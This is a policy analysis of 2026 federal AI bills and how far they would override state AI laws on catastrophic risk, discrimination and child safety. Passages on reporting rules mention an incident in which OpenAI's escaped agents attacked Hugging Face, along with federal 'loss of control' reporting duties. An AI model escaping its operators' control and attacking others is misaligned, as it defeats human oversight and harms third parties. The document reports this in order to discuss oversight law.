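On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also dealt with schools, jobs and cybersecurity. For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept their general laws and their power over what happens at or after release.

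Trahan explained the division in an interview with Hendrix in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). She thought a single federal standard made sense for the model itself, but states should keep control where AI systems interact with people, in decisions about housing, hiring, health care and credit. She would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal rules. "A preemption provision in a bill with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium," she said. The three-year limit was meant to make Congress revisit the law.

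Her reasoning largely explains why the two kinds of state law fared differently here. The draft included a federal version of SB 53, so its sponsors could present preemption as an exchange. It included nothing comparable on discrimination, as J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen correctly complained to Gizmodo. But a bill that addressed algorithmic discrimination would also have given its sponsors a reason to override state laws on it.

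Bargaining probably mattered too. Obernolte had supported a moratorium that would have blocked Colorado's act, so he had shown no wish to protect such laws. Trahan called state power over the use of AI a red line she had held throughout the negotiations. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and few Democrats would have voted to weaken civil rights laws.

The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts the state laws into three groups:

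- The draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois safety act.
- It would preempt California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of SB 942, a California law that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.
- It would preserve laws on civil rights, labor, consumer privacy and other general subjects, along with product liability claims.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text does not distinguish between "federalizing" state laws and "preempting" them, although "federalize" sounds gentler. California could not have enforced either SB 53 or AB 2013, but the federal replacements would have differed. Frontier developers would have had federal duties much like those in SB 53, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce them. Smaller developers would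 have had no federal duty to describe their training data, and voluntary standards would have replaced the watermark requirements.

For frontier developers, the federal version was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Bullock found that it copied some of California's disclosure rules almost word for word, but it would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand more. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate.

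### Whose definition of catastrophe?

The draft defined catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, but SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the three state laws, notes that the federal definition left out that condition. Suppose criminals use a model to attack a hundred small clinics over a year, and one patient at each is seriously injured. Each attack falls far below California's threshold of more than 50 people, but the draft might have counted the attacks together.

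In July, the sponsors restored the single-incident condition when they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses California's thresholds for casualties and damage and nearly the same list of dangers, but adds cyber weapons. It also covers any help with a weapon if that help is not publicly available, whereas California's law covers only expert-level help.

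A more practical difference is which incidents companies must report. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report its escaped agents' attack on Hugging Face under SB 53, because the attack hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without requiring any harm, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack under that bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, evidently had the attack in mind when she said in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

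Like California's definition, both federal ones leave out discrimination.

### How far would "development" have reached?

The June draft's sponsors meant to leave discrimination laws alone, but its wording might not have done so. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many state laws regulate the development and use of AI together. For example, a state could have forbidden employers to use the hiring tool that penalizes gaps in a résumé if the tool discriminated unlawfully, because that is a rule about use. But if the state also required the tool's developer to correct the fault, the developer might have had to retrain the model, and training counted as development under the draft.

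Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, courts would probably strike down a rule about selling or using AI if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trained its models.

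On this basis, he thought the draft would almost certainly displace SB 26-189, which replaced Colorado's discrimination act, and the Texas law that bans developing AI with the intent to discriminate. He seems right about the Texas rule on developing systems, but "almost certainly" looks too strong for Colorado. Most of SB 26-189 requires employers, lenders and landlords to give notices, explanations and human review, none of which involves building a model. The draft was more likely to displace its rule that developers must give their customers documentation, though Colorado could have argued that the documents accompany a finished product.

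Bullock worried more that the draft would block future state laws. The three state catastrophe laws were meant as a beginning, and the draft would have stopped states from building on them in 2027, 2028 and 2029, just as the risks were growing. He thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that enacting it as written would do more harm than good.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

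The July bill answered much of this criticism. Its sponsors abandoned the broad category of "development" and listed three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks of that work;
- reports to government of safety and security incidents.

The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the federal act would perform, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the targets. Bullock had called this kind of one-for-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise".

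The bill also explicitly lets states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. States may regulate the companies and people who use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection laws, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models. They may also pass laws to protect minors from AI and decide how their own governments buy and use it. These last two exceptions resemble exemptions that Trump's December order promised for a federal bill, but the order has no counterpart to the protection for civil rights laws.

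#### What would remain of SB 53?

The answer depends first on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean duties that a state creates after Congress acts. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so all of it would survive, and only later additions would be preempted. "New" could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones. California could then keep the duties it shares with the federal act but would lose any others. The sponsors' summary contradicts the first reading, because a clause aimed at SB 53 would make little sense if it left SB 53 untouched. A court might give the summary some weight, but it would start with the words of the statute, and California has a respectable argument based on those words.

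If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California could no longer make companies publish safety frameworks, report on new models or report incidents. Its whistleblower protections should survive, because none of the bill's three subjects covers retaliation against employees. The rule that a company must follow its published framework could arguably survive too, because following a framework is different from disclosing information, which is the bill's first subject.

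Read literally, the list would block a state from asking for a safety report but might let it ban the release of a dangerous model, as New York's legislature voted to do in June 2025, because a flat ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill's preemption clause does not settle whether a state could impose such a ban. A developer would surely argue that the ban obstructs the federal system, in which the commerce secretary can suspend a model by emergency order, and a court could agree.

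In exchange, Californians would get a yearly audit of large frontier developers, and the very largest would also need licensed organizations to assess their precautions continuously. Penalties would be as high as $1 million per violation per day, and California's attorney general could choose to enforce the federal rules. The bill also counts a company as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A heavily funded lab with few customers could meet that test while staying far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

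The emergency order procedure would also limit the president. An initial order would expire after 45 days, and one based on the secretary's full findings after 90, though the secretary could renew them. Federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. If the administration acted against Fable 5 because of such a risk, it would have had to use the procedure, which includes a hearing and the right to appeal to a court.

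#### What would remain of a hiring law?

Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software would almost certainly survive, because it regulates employers and has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Colorado's original 2024 act would probably have survived too, including its duties on developers, which the June draft had put in doubt. The exception for civil rights laws does not cover duties on developers, but the federal ban probably would not have applied to Colorado's duties in the first place, because an assessment of bias in hiring is not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

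The subject of incident reports is worded more loosely and includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. The 2024 act required developers to report discrimination they discovered to the attorney general, and a developer might have argued that this was an incident report. That argument would be weak because the bill's examples are stolen models, loss of control and catastrophic harm.

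| Version | What states would lose | SB 53 | A state law on discriminatory hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Power to regulate AI development | Displaced | General bans survive; duties on the tool's developer probably fall |
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Mostly displaced, with similar federal duties instead | Employers' duties survive; developers' duties in doubt |
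| FRONTIER Act, July | "New" duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incidents | Core probably displaced; whistleblower protections survive | Survives, probably including developers' duties |
| Trahan's revision, November | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Stricter parts survive | Survives |

The FRONTIER Act was narrower than the June draft but more lasting, because its section on state laws has no expiry date. At a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House had opposed, criticized the FRONTIER Act for a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The three-year freeze was in the June draft, and the FRONTIER Act's permanent ban should have worried him more.

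### Unions, safety groups and companies

Unions and many state legislators rejected the June draft because it took power from the states, whatever it offered in return. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, said that any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they predicted technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. Their fear was reasonable, given how broadly Bullock thought courts would read the June wording.

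AI safety groups were divided. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the loss of state power "a generational mistake", and the Alliance for Secure AI thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock believed most safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the state catastrophe laws it replaced. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the July version, saying in a statement published by Capitol Releases that it showed "we can move fast and still get this right".

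EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, does not oppose a federal law. On the December panel, he argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If a state law contradicted the federal one, courts could resolve the conflict under ordinary preemption rules, without a special clause. That approach would leave SB 53 in force wherever a company could obey both laws.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, wanted one consistent standard for all 50 states, but he said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". His examples of conflict were about children's online safety, where some states require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not resolve those conflicts, because it lets states keep their laws on minors. Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organizations, and CCIA was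 not among them.

Other industry groups liked preemption more than the requirements that came with it. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. NetChoice objected that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The largest developers seem less worried. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said in September that they and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

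Anthropic wrote its own federal bill and circulated it privately in Congress before Politico published it in October. The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term catastrophic danger. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those are the same three subjects as in the FRONTIER Act.

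Safety advocates protested that Anthropic's leaked bill was too weak. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, so even a company that agrees with a state's catastrophe law may want to stop states from legislating on the subject.

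### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. The revision would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ten days later, her office had still not released the full text, as Broadband Breakfast noted.

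A federal floor would preserve stricter state catastrophe laws instead of overriding them. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, while California's 15-day deadline would add nothing. States could also pass new, stricter laws, including requirements for the kill switch and the audits that Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts to consider. Hiring laws would be no worse off than under the July version.

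Someone would have to decide which law protects people more, and that will not always be obvious. SB 53 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on audits but stronger on whistleblowers. If a court compared the two laws as wholes, federal law might override all of SB 53. If it compared them one duty at a time, California could keep its stricter provisions, and companies would have to follow a mixture of the two laws. The second approach seems closer to the purpose of a floor, but Congress would do well to specify it in the statute.

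Two other bills appeared in the weeks after Trahan's summary. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like Trahan's revision, neither would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to ban enforcement of nearly all state AI laws.

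Trahan may have lost her Republican partner because of the shift. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, though she said they were still talking. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. There was no sign of that vote by early December.

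### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and, from January 2027, will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial reason for how they voted.

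The result makes a federal ceiling on state laws much less likely, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. Trahan's draft had already met opposition within her own party in June, when the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Crowell & Moring, a law firm, expects the new majorities to press for legislation on civil rights as well as on frontier models. A federal bill on AI discrimination would raise the question of whether stronger state laws on that subject should survive, which the FRONTIER Act avoided.

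Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now be willing to pass the laws that a federal floor would protect, and more attorneys general may want to enforce a federal act if Congress lets them.

But Trump is still president, and the December order is still in force. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that he thinks 60 votes are probably attainable for an AI bill, but that a veto would be very hard to overcome without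 weakening the bill. The new majority can stop Congress from displacing state laws, but it cannot enact a federal floor without Republican help.

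## Did catastrophe laws last because they were narrow?

What a law required seems to have mattered more than which harm it addressed. Between 2024 and 2026, states rejected or removed most of the duties that would have made companies prevent harm in advance, whether the harm was catastrophe or discrimination. They were more willing to keep duties to publish, notify and report. Limiting a bill to catastrophe did not protect it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophic harm. Utah's frontier AI bill would have required little more than safety plans and incident reports, and it failed after the White House opposed it. Meanwhile, an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring software took effect on schedule.

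### Four tests of durability

Colorado's 2024 discrimination act stayed on the books for two years without ever binding a company. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a law is still on the books, has taken effect, has survived attacks by the executive branch and in court, and would survive an act of Congress. For the last question, the table uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, because the full text of Representative Lori Trahan's revision was not public in late November.

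| State law | On the books? | In effect? | Attacks so far | Under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (catastrophe) | Yes | Since January 2026 | Criticism in a draft executive order; no known suit | Core probably displaced |
| New York's RAISE Act (catastrophe) | Yes, in a weaker form | From January 2027 | No known suit | Core probably displaced |
| Illinois's safety act (catastrophe) | Yes | Partly from January 2027, mostly from January 2028 | No known suit | Core probably displaced |
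| Colorado's 2024 act (discrimination) | No | Never | Named in Trump's order; suit by xAI and the Justice Department | Would probably have survived |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (notice and human review) | Yes | From January 2027, but a court order blocks enforcement | Pause in xAI's suit covers it; FTC criticism | Survives |
| Illinois's employment law (discrimination) | Yes | Since January 2026 | No known suit | Survives |
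| Texas's act (many harms, mostly intentional) | Yes | Since January 2026 | No known suit | Mostly survives |

All three catastrophe laws remain on the books, but only California's is in force. Nobody appears to have sued over any of them, so their survival doesn't show that they would hold up in court. They would be most vulnerable if Congress acted to override them.

Illinois's employment law and Texas's act have the best records in the table, and neither is a catastrophe law. Texas's act forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports penalties of up to $200,000 a day for a continuing violation. Texas's act would be less secure under some other federal plans. When the White House published its framework in March, law professor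 Saurabh Vishnubhakat told AP that a federal law along those lines could "knock out parts of Texas's AI code", and that having a Republican governor would not save it.

### Three kinds of narrowness

A law can be narrow because it covers few harms, covers few companies, or requires little of those companies. Comparing SB 53 with Colorado's 2024 act can't show which kind of narrowness mattered, because SB 53 is narrow in all three ways and Colorado's act was broad in all three.

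The mixed cases are more useful for testing this explanation. SB 1047 covered few harms and few companies but demanded a lot of those companies. Illinois's employment law covers ordinary employers throughout the state. Texas's act covers many harms and many companies, but most of it prohibits only intentional conduct. If covering few harms were enough for a bill to succeed, SB 1047 and Utah's bill would probably both be law, and Illinois's employment law would have faced more opposition than either.

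### Few regulated companies

A law that binds a handful of developers should face less opposition within its state than one that binds every employer and landlord. Colorado fits this pattern well. Almost none of the employers and public bodies that complained about its 2024 act would have had a reason to fight California's SB 53. Hendrix names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as examples of companies above the June federal draft's revenue threshold, which is the same as California's.

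Narrowness doesn't explain the outcomes in Utah and Illinois. Utah's bill used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast, but it still failed. Local opposition can't have been strong, since a House committee approved the bill without dissent. Illinois's employment law has lasted even though it regulates far more businesses than SB 53.

Covering only a few companies also has disadvantages. Those companies are rich enough to fight back, as the campaign against Alex Bores showed. And Congress can easily write a federal rule for five companies, which makes a state rule for the same five easier to replace.

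### Disclosure instead of prevention

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, sponsors of catastrophe bills changed what the bills required. When the Carnegie Endowment compared three of them in July 2025, all three had moved away from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. Sponsors of discrimination bills retreated in much the same way. Five measures between 2024 and 2026 contained a strong duty to prevent harm:

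- SB 1047 required outside audits and a kill switch, and Newsom vetoed it.
- New York's legislature voted to ban the release of unsafe models, and Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed.
- Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care against discrimination, and the state repealed it.
- Virginia's bill required the same, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.
- The first Texas bill required reasonable care and impact assessments, and legislators took both out.

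No company ever had to comply with these duties, either in the two measures on catastrophe or in the three on discrimination. This is the best reason to think that the kind of duty mattered more than the kind of harm.

Disclosure laws have generally fared better than preventive ones, but there are exceptions here too. Utah's bill relied mainly on disclosure and still failed. Illinois's employment law and Texas's act go beyond disclosure by forbidding certain results or conduct, but they mostly leave a company alone until something goes wrong. States have accepted duties to publish information and bans that they enforce after the fact, but have mostly backed away from making companies investigate and reduce risks beforehand to a standard set by the state.

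The annual audit in Illinois's safety act is the clearest exception among the surviving catastrophe laws, though it may be mild in practice. Bullock points out that developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who will compete to be the least troublesome. The act also gives no Illinois agency explicit authority to write rules against this.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Federal officials kept criticizing Colorado's act, which penalized unequal effects, even after its repeal. They have apparently never sued over Texas's act, which penalizes only intent. This is what we would expect if the argument over disparate impact were decisive.

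But Illinois's employment law penalizes discriminatory *effects*, and no known lawsuit has challenged it. The partisan dispute also explains little about Colorado's decision to rewrite its act. The governor and legislative leaders who rewrote it were Democrats, and since 2024 they had complained mainly about compliance costs and liability. The dispute therefore explains which law the president named much better than it explains which laws the states kept.

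Not all Republicans oppose auditing AI for bias, either. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft federal law in March 2026 that would require audits of "high-risk" AI systems. The audits would check for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The idea is similar to Colorado's, but it protects people based on their politics instead of their race or sex.

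### Companies, new dangers and governors

The evidence is mixed on whether support from AI companies helped catastrophe laws pass. Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly back California's SB 53, which passed despite OpenAI's lobbying against it. In Utah, the White House's opposition seems to have mattered most. Companies may have helped more through their existing practices than by endorsing bills. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on writing and publishing safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. A developer that already publishes a framework loses little when a state requires one. By contrast, probably few of the employers covered by Colorado's 2024 act were already writing yearly bias assessments when it passed.

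Growing evidence of dangerous capabilities explains what happened in 2026 better than what happened in 2025. The Illinois House passed its safety act without opposition in the month after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on July 21, the same day that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems shut down. These bills must have been in preparation already, so the attack probably affected the attention they got more than it affected their contents.

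Newsom and Hochul, however, signed their catastrophe laws in 2025, before either event. Utah's bill failed in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. According to Keith, its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told a Washington panel in December that he will reintroduce it in the coming session. He will do so as a state senator, having beaten an incumbent by 69.5 to 30.5 percent in the June primary. If the same bill passes in 2027 with Trump still in office, the new evidence of danger will be a likely reason.

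The governor's position is consistent with the outcome in nearly every case. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, and Governor Jared Polis expressed doubts about Colorado's act on the day he signed it. Only Utah's bill failed before reaching a governor.

This explanation fits so well partly because governors sign and veto bills, but it doesn't explain why they took these positions. By September 2026 Newsom was reconsidering ideas he had vetoed two years earlier. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), from the liberal newsletter The Big Picture, describes him as under pressure from Silicon Valley's political money, a likely presidential campaign, and public alarm after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on September 8 with a warning about superintelligence. At least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, responded within a day by calling for legislation.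 Newsom announced the next day that he had signed two AI bills.

### Too few cases and too little time

There are too few laws to test six explanations, and the possible causes varied together. SB 53 covered few companies, required mainly disclosure, had one developer's support and suited the governor, so any of these could explain why it survived. A law that imposed Colorado's duties only on frontier developers, or SB 53's duties on every employer, could separate these explanations, but no state has passed one. Utah may need its own explanation, because a Republican legislature was considering a bill that a Republican White House had condemned. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

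The laws are also very young. It has been 14 months since Newsom signed SB 53. Fourteen months after its own signing, Colorado's 2024 act was also intact and had not even been delayed, but legislators repealed it ten months later.

### Child safety and deepfakes

Federal proposals have repeatedly spared a third group of state laws, those on children's safety and sexual deepfakes. The 2025 compromise on the moratorium, Trump's December order, his March framework and the FRONTIER Act all made or promised some exception for laws that protect children.

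Congress has also passed its own deepfake law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. That December, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The next month, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, another bill on AI and sexual exploitation, after users of xAI's Grok mass-produced sexual images of people without their consent.

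These laws require more than disclosure. The federal act makes platforms take images down, and Colorado's chatbot law makes companies estimate users' ages and shield teenagers from sexual content. So legislators will impose duties to prevent harm when enough people demand them. Bullock gives a political reason for the exemptions: child-safety laws have "politically potent constituencies", and a federal bill that overrides them without offering any child protection in return creates needless opposition.

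Who the victims are probably matters too. A parent who has lost a child can name the chatbot and the company involved and tell the story to a senator. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool usually never finds out why. The victims of a future AI catastrophe can't organize because they haven't been harmed yet, so catastrophe laws depend on researchers, advocates and politicians to speak for them.

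Even so, child safety as a subject is protected more reliably than any particular child-safety law. Narrow child-safety bills attracted support from both parties in late 2025, but broader ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act divided them over preemption and enforcement, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expected state rules on companion chatbots to survive the June 2026 federal draft because they apply after a model's release. Bullock was less sure about laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, because a company might have to change how it trains its model to comply. Utah's frontier bill failed even though it included child-protection plans.

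### What voters say

Public opinion does not explain why discrimination laws did worse. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked the same 1,202 adults about several harms (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Before they answered, the program gave them a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal.

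| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government test, before use, of AI that makes decisions about people's lives, checking for legal violations, biased decisions and security flaws | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| A ban on deepfakes in political advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% |

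The proposed test is much stricter than anything in Colorado's 2024 act, which never required government approval. Republicans supported the test slightly more than Democrats did. The question's wording may have helped, because it combined bias with security and lawbreaking and did not mention race, sex or disparate impact. A question about adjusting hiring software to narrow a gap between racial groups would probably divide the parties more. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent also found the arguments against regulating such systems convincing, though more respondents found the arguments in favor convincing.

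The survey did not cover frontier models, but later polls did. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and had them choose between two approaches. One required safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from making biological weapons and AI from evading human control. The other had no regulation and made users responsible for illegal activity. Voters preferred the required measures by 78 to 8 percent. However, the institute has argued for stricter AI rules, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative. Support fell to 59 percent when the question was simply whether the federal government should test the most capable models for national security risks.

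In the same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found 89 percent support for making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". Support for independent review before release was the same. The percentages for and against disclosure add up to 100, so that question apparently had no "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute offered that option and found 71 percent support for mandatory safety testing before release. The difference in answer options therefore explains part of the gap between the two polls, and comparing 89 percent for catastrophe rules with 79 percent for bias tests would show little.

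The best sample comes from a late September AP-NORC poll, which recruited 2,140 adults at random rather than relying on volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as a priority, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. The parties largely agreed on both goals but divided more over the environment and competition with other countries. Voters evidently want protection from everyday harms as well as catastrophe.

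These polls measure approval, but they don't show whether anyone would vote against a legislator who repealed a bias test. Colorado's legislators apparently did not expect many people to.

Only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents, and 20 percent of the Republicans among them, would bar states from regulating AI. But half of all respondents would let states act only until Congress passes a law, while 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. Supporters and opponents of a federal ceiling could both cite the answer that half chose, because it leaves open what should happen to existing state laws once Congress acts.

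### Is a narrow bill good strategy?

Trahan defends a focus on catastrophic risk as a first step. She told Hendrix that her June draft, which also dealt with jobs, was "not the one AI framework to rule them all". She thinks reporting and audits should come first because legislators can take up many other subjects once they can see how the models work. Like her, Fiefia would divide the work between Congress and the states, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states keeping authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

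Critics answer that a focus on catastrophe neglects people whom AI companies harm now. "Silicon Valley billionaires want us to believe that AI robots will destroy humanity," Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wrote to supporters in September, according to The Big Picture. She called the "tech oligarchs" the biggest threat. She takes the danger from superintelligence seriously enough to co-sponsor a bill to ban it, but she also wants to use existing laws against companies that cause harm.

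Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make a related complaint in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In 2023 they asked the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to include people "directly affected by poorly designed AI systems" in his work on AI. He instead held nine closed forums, which they say gave technology executives extraordinary access. Several bills then failed, including those on high-risk AI systems. Hickok and Rotenberg object to secrecy more than to catastrophe laws, but their objection would also apply to a narrow bill that a few experts and companies negotiated in private.

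State experience gives little support to the idea that catastrophe laws push discrimination laws aside. California and Illinois have both kinds. In June 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, Polis promised to rewrite Colorado's act. The danger is greater in Congress, because preemption is the main thing industry wants from Democrats. If Democrats trade it for rules on frontier models, they may have nothing left to offer for rules on hiring software. Trahan's best answer is that the July bill trades away very little, since states would keep their hiring laws and companies that wanted a single national rule for hiring tools would still have to bargain for one.

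Others worry that narrow state laws make federal preemption more likely. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reports. His group ran ads in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, would also reject a ceiling, but he accepts that federal rules could override state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

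Bullock shares part of this worry. Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, so a federal ceiling could lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely. But he thinks a federal replacement could be an improvement, because no state agency can match the Commerce Department's ability to write and enforce technical rules.

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI law, so broad laws would not have been safer from Congress. The narrow laws gave Congress specific duties to copy, which made it easier to write a bill that replaced those duties instead of just removing them. Carson's objection is strong against a federal ceiling but much weaker against the floor that Trahan proposed in November.

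Connecticut combined several narrow measures in one act, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026. It protects whistleblowers at large frontier developers, regulates companion chatbots and automated employment decisions, and requires companies to mark AI-generated content. Most of it was due to take effect on October 1, and the chatbot rules in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Safety advocates, parents and workers each have a reason to defend part of the act. The rules on hiring could also remain in force if Congress overrode those for frontier developers.
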